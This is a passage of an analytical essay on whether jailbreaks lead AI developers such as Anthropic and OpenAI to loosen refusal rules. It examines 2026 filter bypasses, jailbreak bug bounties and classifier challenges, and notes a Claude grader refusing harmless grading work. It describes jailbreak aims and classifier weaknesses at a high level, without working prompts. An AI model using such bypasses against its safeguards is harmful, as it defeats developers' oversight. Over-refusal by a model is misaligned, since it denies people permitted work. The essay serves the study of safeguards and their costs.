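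The filter also probably gives little protection against this particular technique. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration, so an attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers got could probably still get it. For the same reason, an honest programmer may lose little on an easy task. They lose more on a hard task, where Fable 5's extra ability matters, but there the filter may also hold back an attacker.

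### The jailbreak Pliny withheld

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to publish it, for fear that it would lead to more bans on models. Nobody can check the claim while the jailbreak stays secret, and Anthropic's response to the June post is a reason not to take it on trust. The claim is plausible, though. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July and disclosed in its system card that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in pre-release testing, often within hours.

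Pliny has long wanted developers to remove their filters, and published jailbreaks to show that filters do not work. After June, publishing a jailbreak might instead cause everyone to lose access to the model, including the people Pliny hoped to free from the filters. Fable 5's withdrawal followed a company's report, not a public post, so Pliny may have overestimated the danger. But the government reacted strongly to a narrow bypass, and it could well react at least as strongly to a universal one.

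Withholding a jailbreak gives strangers less chance to misuse it, but it leaves the vulnerability open unless the finder tells the developer privately, for example through Anthropic's new reporting programme. It can also hide evidence that a filter blocks harmless material. Ma reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that after the order companies might also become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government and might keep more of their models in-house.

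### Which way the rule moved

Jailbreaks can correct overbroad rules only if developers loosen rules because people keep getting round them. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that a successful bypass had exposed harmless work that its filter blocked only as a precaution. This was about as strong a case for loosening the filter as could be expected, but Anthropic made it stricter.

The difference in penalties explains much of this. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best model over a bypass, while it was preparing to go public. When the filter blocks a harmless request, the customer is annoyed but usually gets an answer from the fallback anyway. A company in that position will tend to tighten its filters after a jailbreak, even one it considers unimportant, and other developers could draw the same lesson without suffering a similar loss.

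In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned that many users had called Fable 5's safeguards overly broad. The government was accusing the company of carelessness, and Anthropic cited these complaints in its defence as evidence that the safeguards were strong.

This case may not be typical, because most jailbreaks concern things like swearing or explicit fiction, which are unlikely to prompt a letter from a Commerce Secretary. A developer under less pressure might respond to a bypass by reconsidering whether it needs the rule. Anthropic did loosen some of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters in September, but that was more than two months after the bypass, which had first led it to tighten the filter.

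## When refusal rules were loosened, and what prompted it

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak to get Claude Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In September, Anthropic began letting anyone use Claude Fable 5.1 for much the same work. This looks like what the protest theory predicts, since people got round a rule and the developer then dropped it, but Anthropic also had several other reasons to drop it. Developers had other reasons for relaxing most of the rules they have relaxed since 2021, too.

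### Five questions about a loosened rule

Before crediting a jailbreak with a change, one would want to know:

1. What changed? A developer may permit something it used to forbid, apply the same rule more accurately, or only tell users more about it.
2. When did it change, and had the developer already planned to change it?
3. What reason did the developer give?
4. Had jailbreaks targeted this rule beforehand?
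5. Could complaints, competition, better classifiers or politics explain the change just as well?

The timing and target of a jailbreak can rule it out as the cause of a loosened refusal rule, but they are weak evidence that it was the cause. Jailbreakers have attacked almost every kind of refusal, so some jailbreak will have come before almost any change. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls this kind of check a hoop test. An explanation must pass it to remain plausible, but many false explanations pass too. He contrasts it with a smoking gun, which is rare but nearly conclusive. A developer's statement that a jailbreak had persuaded it to allow something would come close to a smoking gun.

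### Finding vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1

Anthropic first relaxed the rule on a different model, the cheaper Claude Opus 5, which it released on 24 July, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). According to the model's system card, which sets out its safety tests, Anthropic designed Opus 5's filters to block the same things as Fable 5's, with one notable exception. Users may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files companies ship. Attackers more often work from binaries because they usually lack the source. Anthropic says it made the exception because finding bugs is a core part of writing secure software, for hobbyists as well as engineers.

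Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, extends the exception to Fable, but the filters still block exploit development. Amazon's researchers would therefore no longer need a jailbreak for most of what they got in June, though the filters should stop the code they obtained for exploiting one of the flaws.

There is a reasonable case that the jailbreak prompted the change. It came first, and it unlocked the task that Anthropic later allowed. It could also plausibly have shaped Anthropic's reasoning. After Amazon's report, Anthropic pointed out that weaker models could find the same flaws, and in early July it made that the test of what Fable should be free to find. Anthropic added that security experts have long thought responsibly published vulnerability reports help defenders more than attackers, and that the US government takes a similar view. Without the June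 dispute, Anthropic might not have reached this position so soon.

But before anyone reported the jailbreak, Anthropic had said it planned to loosen the filters. At the launch on 9 June, it called them stricter than ideal and said it aimed to reduce false positives as it refined them.

The models' abilities also explain where the new line runs. Fable is the same model as Mythos with more safeguards, so Anthropic's tests of Mythos show what Fable could do without them:

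| Model, with safeguards off | Caused at least a crash in open-source software | Built a full exploit for Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% of targets | 8.8% of trials |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 98.0% |

Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as the Mythos models do, but is much worse at turning them into attacks. Once anyone could use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, a rule against using Fable for this protected very little, whether or not anyone had jailbroken Fable.

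Anthropic probably allowed it on Opus 5 partly for commercial reasons. Opus 4.8 had been able to find the flaws in Amazon's report, so if Anthropic had carried Fable's rule over to Opus 5, customers who upgraded might have lost that ability. Anthropic expected defensive users to find Opus 5 about as permissive as earlier Opus models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5's cybersecurity filters should intervene around 85% less often than Fable 5's.

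Jailbreaks may even have slowed the loosening. Once a developer trusts its filter to resist them, it can narrow its safety margin and block fewer harmless requests. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack its safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the test tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to carry over readily to other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Anthropic kept a wider margin on the more capable Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 while it works on the filter's robustness and error rate. If Anthropic sets the margin by how well the filter resists attacks, every successful jailbreak gives it a reason to keep blocking harmless requests.

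Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters than from the previous ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also describes this as 60% fewer false positives. The two descriptions are not quite equivalent, because some of the blocks that disappeared were correct under the old rule, which Anthropic changed.

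The baseline for the 60% cut is also a problem, because the previous filters probably include the one that Anthropic tightened after the jailbreak. If, to use invented numbers, the tightening had raised interventions from 100 a day to 125, a 60% cut would leave 50, which is 50% below the launch level. Part of the cut would then come from Anthropic reversing its own response to the jailbreak. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so it has loosened the filter overall, but by an unknown amount.

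Customer feedback is the better-supported explanation. Anthropic presents the new filters, along with lower prices and new privacy options, as steps towards addressing that feedback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, had already described Opus 5 as an answer to some of the complaints about Fable. Neither source is conclusive. Companies often say that they listen to customers, and Anthropic, which had just lost its best model for over two weeks because of a jailbreak, had little reason to say publicly that the jailbreak was a valid objection to its refusals.

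Complaints and commercial pressure would most likely have led Anthropic to loosen this rule anyway, and the June dispute probably helped it decide where to set the new limit. That influence would have come from a business partner's report and the public row that followed. Amazon's researchers do not seem to have been protesting, and they were not part of a public jailbreak community.

### Limits that users could not see

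Anthropic's fastest reversal of 2026 involved no known jailbreak. Fable 5 launched with a restriction on requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When a filter detected such a request, Anthropic had the model give a worse answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and expected it to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic.

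Critics found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it helped people who argue that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that it would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

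Complaints clearly caused this change. A better classifier or a competitor's release could hardly have made the difference in one day. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before, which may have made it more sensitive to bad publicity, but the publicity came from the complaints.

Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, so flagged requests now go openly to Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought it would be "a whole lot better" to drop this category of refusals entirely.

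The change may have increased the number of harmless requests that Anthropic blocks. The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new filters. In a statement that Willison quotes, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic thus hid the limit partly because people might probe the filter, as jailbreakers do.

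A jailbreaker could hardly have exposed the limit by testing the model, because someone who got a mediocre answer about training infrastructure would have had no way of knowing that a filter was responsible. People could object because Anthropic had written the policy down in a very long document, which some of them read.

It also helped that the people affected were well known. Three requests in 10,000 is not many, but the people likely to make them include prominent researchers with large audiences. A filter that wrongly blocked many more teenagers writing horror stories might not have prompted an apology.

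### Biology questions

Anthropic's largest measured loosening was in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 should now answer users' questions on subjects such as symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5.

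Anthropic knew when it launched Fable 5 that it was blocking too much. The model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because Anthropic had become less sure that its older, narrow filter for bioweapons questions was enough. It reasoned that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. On launch day it said it hoped to narrow the filter as soon as possible. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

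To narrow the filter, Anthropic staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that define which content it should block. They described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. The rules became looser and the filter became more accurate, but Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed.

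Jailbreaks explain little of this loosening. In its account of the August change, Anthropic doesn't mention Pliny the Liberator's chemistry screenshots from the launch. It does say that the classifier has to withstand jailbreaks, which is one reason a precise classifier takes so long to build. Anthropic needed a classifier that could tell questions about blood tests apart from dangerous ones, not proof that those questions were harmless.

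Anthropic also had better evidence than jailbreaks about which harmless requests it was blocking. It said it would use the 30 days of customer data it keeps to find false positives as well as jailbreaks. To check its cybersecurity filters, it sampled ordinary traffic, which included people who had never tried a jailbreak. It then had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions and counted how many of those the filters blocked.

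The update did less for protein-design researchers, whose complaint was perhaps the best documented. Weidener and colleagues had shown in May that some Claude models refused many protein-design tasks involving ordinary human proteins, and Anthropic still treats molecular design as dual-use. Researchers can apply for looser safeguards, but everyone else gets the fallback. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the current version, Anthropic still warns that many biology and cybersecurity queries go to less capable models.

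### OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec

On 12 February 2025, OpenAI published a much longer, 63-page version of its Model Spec, in which it promised "intellectual freedom". The model should still withhold detailed bomb-making instructions, but no idea was inherently off limits for discussion as long as the conversation did not cause significant harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* describes the new version as a shift away from extreme caution on sensitive topics. It also reports a plan for a mode that would allow some adult content.

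Jailbreakers had attacked the older restrictions, including those on sexual content and swearing, before they were loosened. The timing is therefore consistent with jailbreaking having prompted the changes, but the same would be true for almost any rule about sex or offensive language.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gives other reasons. The company says it drew on outside feedback about the first version, its own alignment research and what it had learned from deploying its models. It had also run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, who reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules, and it says early findings "directly informed some modifications". This is more specific credit than jailbreakers got, though OpenAI concedes that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives and does not say which rules they changed.

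The lessons OpenAI says it learned from deployment could include lessons from jailbreaks. A company that watches people use its models will see some of them get around refusals, and may conclude that some of those refusals were silly. It will also see people ask an ordinary question, get a refusal and give up. OpenAI's phrase does not distinguish between the two.

Politics and competition are also serious alternative explanations, since they would have given OpenAI reason to relax its rules on controversial subjects even if nobody had ever jailbroken ChatGPT. Donald Trump had returned to office about three weeks earlier, and Republicans had accused technology companies of censorship for years. Elon Musk's company xAI had been advertising Grok since 2023 as a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions others rejected.

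It is also unclear how much the new rules changed the responses users got. OpenAI tested its models on difficult prompts and found that they followed the Spec's principles much better than its best system had the previous May. It attributed some of the improvement to policy changes but most of it to better alignment. Any drop in refusals that users noticed in 2025 may therefore have come mainly from models making fewer mistakes.

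### Adult content in ChatGPT

ChatGPT still had no adult mode in September 2026, even though sexual fiction should be one of the easiest cases for the protest theory. Many people wanted such fiction, jailbreakers had been unlocking it since 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive eventually agreed with them in public.

OpenAI itself raised the idea of allowing adult material. Its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, said the company was exploring whether it could do so responsibly in age-appropriate settings. Users and developers then supported the idea by asking for a "grown-up mode". In October 2025, Altman promised erotica for verified adults, saying he wanted ChatGPT to "treat adult users like adults", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

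OpenAI then delayed the feature twice. In late March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had put it on hold indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) called this OpenAI's third big product reversal in a week, after the company closed its video app Sora and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney.

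The objections were mainly about children and emotional dependence. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the mode, and that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company's age check had also mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have let through about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18.

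TechSpot reports that investors had watched xAI face legal threats and bans in some regions after people used Grok to digitally undress women and children in photographs, and that OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides. It adds that OpenAI was cutting what it called "side quests" to focus on business customers. According to Android Authority, OpenAI now wants to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides.

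The age-based change that OpenAI introduced made the rules stricter. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI began enrolling every user it could identify as under 18 in a version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. On 6 September, the Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotica.

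A jailbreak can show that an explicit story is harmless to the adult who asked for it, but OpenAI had more or less accepted that. It had not found a way to give such stories to adults without also giving them to millions of children, and it had begun to worry about adults' attachment to the chatbot. Further jailbreaks would not have helped with either problem.

### Companion and storytelling apps

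Two older disputes about sexual content ended better for users, at least in part. One involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that Latitude originally built on OpenAI's models. Wired reported in May 2021 that OpenAI had found players generating sexual stories about children and told Latitude to act. Latitude had introduced a filter that April. It flagged innocent phrases such as "eight-year-old laptop", and staff could read the private stories it caught.

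Players protested and gave the game bad reviews. Some left for NovelAI, a rival that launched that summer. Later in 2021 Latitude stopped having moderators review unpublished stories, and it moved away from OpenAI's models. It kept the ban on sexual content involving children.

Players also looked for ways around the filter, but they could put pressure on Latitude much more effectively by posting harmless sentences the filter had blocked, which showed its mistakes, and by cancelling their subscriptions. In Hirschman's terms, they used voice and exit together, and Latitude had to take both seriously because it was a small company that depended on subscribers.

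Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Many users were distressed, and some said their companions had become strangers. Reuters reported in late March that Replika had restored the earlier version for people who had signed up before 1 February.

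Replika restored erotic roleplay for users who had lost it and were complaining, but not for new users. If the company had decided that erotic roleplay was harmless, it would presumably have allowed it for new users too. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, explained the decision by referring to existing users' stories of changed companions, and no jailbreak seems to have played a part.

### From Claude 2.1 to Claude 3, and from Llama 2 to Llama 3

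In early 2024 Anthropic and Meta both reduced refusals without announcing any specific rule changes. Users had complained that Claude 2.1 turned down ordinary requests. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March, it said that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily because they did not understand context well enough, and that the new ones were much less likely to do so.

Meta's Llama 2 had a similar reputation for refusing questions such as how to kill a process on a computer. Meta said in April that changes to the later stages of training had substantially reduced false refusals in Llama 3. Because Llama's weights are public, users who disliked its refusals could retrain the model to remove them, and some published the results. Meta may have noticed these retrained models, but they were evidence of demand for fewer refusals in general and gave little information about which refusals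 were mistaken.

These mistakes were visible without a jailbreak. Both companies were correcting how a model applied rules that most people accepted, and the refusals alone embarrassed them. They also had a competitive reason to change, since customers could easily switch to a model that answered.

### Whether any developer credits jailbreakers

No developer in these cases publicly credited jailbreakers with showing that a rule was wrong. Altman came closest in 2023, when he said that people jailbreak because OpenAI hadn't given them enough control, but he was not explaining a change to a particular rule.

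Developers have reasons not to credit jailbreaks. Thanking a jailbreaker for exposing a bad rule might encourage others to attack good ones, and could alarm a government or an investor. If a developer would admit to a jailbreak's influence only one time in five, and jailbreaks had caused all eight of the changes covered here (adult mode never arrived, so it doesn't count), the chance that nobody would admit it is 0.8 to the power of eight, or about 17%. The silence alone is only moderate evidence against jailbreaks' influence. These eight changes also involved well-known disputes, so the list may miss a small correction for which a developer did thank a jailbreaker.

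Most of the changes can be explained by a documented cause that doesn't involve a jailbreak, and Anthropic had announced before the June bypass that it intended to narrow the Fable 5 filters. When developers discuss jailbreaks, they usually connect them with tighter filters. In June, Anthropic promised to keep updating its classifiers as it learns about new jailbreak techniques, and in the same document it treated false positives as a separate problem to reduce. Vulnerability finding is the only one of the nine cases in which a specific jailbreak plausibly influenced what the developer later allowed.

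| Case | What changed | Developer's stated reason | Had jailbreaks targeted the rule? | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, 2021 | Staff stopped reviewing private stories; the ban itself stayed | Feedback from players | Players sought ways round the filter | Complaints and departing players |
| Replika, March 2023 | Erotic roleplay returned for existing users only | Users' distress at changed companions | Possibly, but with no sign of influence | Complaints |
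| Claude 3, March 2024 | Fewer mistaken refusals | Better understanding of context | Yes, in general | Better training, complaints and competition |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Fewer mistaken refusals | Better training | Yes, and users also retrained the model | Better training, complaints and competition |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | More freedom to discuss sensitive subjects | Feedback, research and experience of deployment | Yes | Feedback, with politics and competition as plausible causes |
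| Adult mode in ChatGPT, 2024–2026 | Promised, then put on hold | Need for research on its effects | Yes, heavily | Not loosened |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Limits became visible but stayed in force | "The wrong tradeoff" | None known | Public outcry |
| Fable 5's biology filter, August 2026 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Planned refinement of a deliberately broad filter | No known serious bypass | Rewritten rules and a better classifier |
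| Vulnerability finding, July–September 2026 | Allowed in source code, first on Opus 5 and then on Fable 5.1 | Secure software development and customer feedback | Yes, in June | Customer feedback and Opus 5's abilities, with the jailbreak as a possible contributor |

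## What bug bounties pay for and what they leave out

Developers rarely thank jailbreakers for showing that a rule is too strict, but some pay well for proof that people can get around their rules. OpenAI offers $50,000 for one kind of jailbreak, and Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a similar one. None of the programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) appears to pay for proof that a refusal was a mistake.

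### From nothing to $50,000

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, it offered up to $20,000 for security flaws in its software and nothing for jailbreaks. It argued that problems with a model's answers are not separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time.

Anthropic avoided this difficulty by choosing a narrower target. According to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company already ran an invite-only programme for safety problems in its released models. In August 2024 it added rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Testers had to get answers to a fixed list of harmful questions, which made success fairly easy to define. They were also attacking a separate filter, which a developer can retrain faster than the model.

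In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000. It kept the programme invite-only so it could give testers timely feedback. That month it also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and public forums, if the jailbreaks unlocked information about biological weapons. Public jailbreak communities can therefore give Anthropic leads on weaknesses in its filters. But *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the company did not explicitly offer money for these reports.

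OpenAI also pays for jailbreaks in biology, which it first did through occasional private campaigns. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July that it was making the programme permanent and raising the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. People can apply at any time, but OpenAI chooses whom to admit, and those it admits must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that requires them to keep their findings secret.

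### What the programmes cover

OpenAI opened a broader public programme on 25 March (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026). It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways round account restrictions such as bans. For example, someone who finds that hidden text on a web page can hijack a user's agent can claim a reward if the attack works at least half the time.

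OpenAI's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, specifically including those that only make a model use rude language or give information that people can easily find with a search engine. This is sensible for a company that wants to prevent harm, but rude jokes and freely available facts are also where a refusal rule is most likely to be too broad. OpenAI ignores these jailbreaks because the material is harmless, but it could equally take that as a reason to review the rule.

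| Programme | What it covers | Top reward for a jailbreak | Entry and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful actions by agents, leaks, account abuse | None | Public |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | By application, with an NDA |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | By application or invitation, with an NDA |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone may report, without an NDA |
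| Google | Prompt injection, data leaks, model theft | None | Jailbreak reports go through the product |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | None | Jailbreaks out of scope |
| SpaceXAI | Ordinary security flaws | None | Jailbreak reports go to an email address |

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, set up after the government's action against Fable 5, has the most generous terms on secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that testers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies about the same jailbreak. The programme does not pay them, however. Anthropic also has an ordinary security bounty, but its May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, which the company asks people to report by email instead.

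The other three companies have kept roughly the position OpenAI held in 2023. A mid-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed Google as excluding jailbreaks, Meta as paying only for privacy and security issues, and xAI as having no bounty. SpaceXAI now has a bounty, but directs complaints about the model to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

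Google prefers to collect jailbreak reports through its products because, it says, fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but could not describe the technique or find out what happened to the report. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

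Even where bounty programmes pay for jailbreaks, they can pay much more for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional security finding can now earn more than three times the biology reward. Sponsors also fund the search for prompt injections, in which a third party attacks the user's agent. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Reflection AI. Defending against such attacks protects users but has little to do with which of their requests a model refuses.

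Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work. The best performer in the company's original competition was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for tricking chatbots, but attacking agents takes more technical skill. Paid testers may therefore become less like the ordinary users who run into refusals.

### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a contest, open to anyone, to test a new kind of safety classifier described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). As with Fable 5's later biology filter, staff trained it on examples based on a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

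The contest ran from 3 to 10 February and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. All 339 passed the first level, so the count may leave out people who failed it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

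Anthropic offered no money until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first entrant to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later also paid the other two successful entrants, for a total of $55,000. That is about $15 for each hour people spent trying, and most of them earned nothing, so many probably entered for the same reasons as the hobbyists who post jailbreaks for free.

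The contest's effects are less clear. Anthropic promised to use the results in later versions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says that the entrants identified key areas for the company to re-examine, but gives no example of a change. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a new design that reads each answer together with the request, because testers had got past classifiers that read them separately. Some winning entries had exploited a similar weakness, so the contest may have contributed to the new design, but the paper does not mention the contest.

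The contest could not have shown that the rule was overbroad, because every question was about chemical weapons. It did reveal over-refusal by accident, when Claude, which Anthropic used to grade the answers, refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question. Entrants mostly ran the grader again.

### What happened to refusal rates

Anthropic's classifiers now block far fewer requests than the first version did:

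| Version | What it guards against | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | About 44% |
| Improved version, by early 2025 | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% |
| Narrower version, by early 2025 | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without it |
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | CBRN weapons | 0.073% |
| Two intermediate designs | CBRN weapons | 0.038% and 0.036% |
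| Production version, December 2025 | CBRN weapons | 0.050% |

Anthropic tested the prototype in its first bounty for universal jailbreaks. The company invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and paid them $95,000 in total. None found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in enough detail. But the prototype refused 44% of all traffic, which is too much for a usable product. Anthropic had made it that strict to see whether the method could resist attack.

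Sharma and colleagues then added to the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained the classifiers on more varied examples. The resulting drop in refusals was by far the largest in the series. It happened before the public contest began, so the contest cannot have caused it.

The later system refused 0.050% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% Cunningham and colleagues measured when they rebuilt the older design. They also compare their 0.050% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which suggests a fall of almost 90%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and was not statistically significant.

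It is also uncertain how much harder the new system is to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous design. If the two were equally robust, testers would have found one weakness or none in the newer system about 48% of the time.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate in one subject. In an invented example, 1% of requests concern chemistry, and a filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, all of them about chemistry. It therefore refuses 5% of chemistry requests. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

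Anthropic paid jailbreakers to find harmful answers that its filter missed, but it used samples of ordinary conversations, sets of benign questions and existing benchmarks to measure how often the filter refused harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as 5% on one benchmark of harmless questions that sound alarming. Anthropic paid no bounties for showing that one of these limits was too high, or that the list of forbidden content included something harmless.

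### Paying for proof that a refusal is wrong

If anything, the rewards have moved further from this kind of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic began paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for those that answered only some of the questions. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers are therefore paid to find broad techniques that produce dangerous detail, and they earn nothing for reporting that the filter blocks a school biology question.

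Developers have some good reasons not to pay for reports of wrongful refusals. These refusals are common and often easy to find, while successful universal jailbreaks are rare. If a service handled 100 million requests a day and wrongly refused 0.025% of them, a reward of $100 for each would cost $2.5 million a day. Some people would also present dangerous requests as harmless to try to get a filter loosened, so experts would have to check the reports. Finally, a company that blocks harmless requests as a safety margin already knows it does this.

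The cost is probably manageable, though. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and makes one payment when several flaws have the same cause. Under similar terms, Anthropic would pay one reward for a thousand refusals caused by one bad rule. The same bounty pays $100 for some reports that merely lead Anthropic to describe a security risk in its documentation. Paying $100 for a report that led the company to correct a rule would be a small extension of that practice.

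Bounties currently pay for stronger enforcement and produce hardly any information about overbroad rules. To set a refusal threshold well, a developer needs to know how much harm comes from answering requests it should refuse and from refusing requests it should answer, but it pays outsiders to look only for the first kind of mistake. Each successful report gives staff a specific flaw to fix, with a deadline if the finder may publish, while complaints about refusals are rarely as easy to act on.

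Stronger enforcement can indirectly help honest users if the developer then narrows its safety margin, but a bounty does not require the developer to do so.

### Secrecy and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave published the fullest critique of these programmes in August 2026. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers and governments. They want stronger safeguards and do not discuss overbroad rules, but several of their objections are relevant to such rules too.

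They object first to the NDAs. Anthropic's biology programme forbids testers to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is unclear whether a tester who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. In ordinary software security, by contrast, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, then published.

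OpenAI's wording also seems to cover evidence of over-refusal. A biologist who saw the filter block twenty harmless questions during a test could not publish that record, though she could presumably ask the same questions again from an ordinary account.

OpenAI does not explain its NDA in its announcement. Anthropic, in its security bounty, asks researchers to coordinate publication to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. Preventing such harm is a strong reason for secrecy before a fix. In biology there is also a reason for some secrecy afterwards, because the instructions the model gave remain dangerous and the same technique may still work on another company's model. But neither reason requires a tester to stay silent forever about having found a jailbreak or how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but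 let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

They also object that companies grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. They welcome Anthropic's draft severity scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other dangers.

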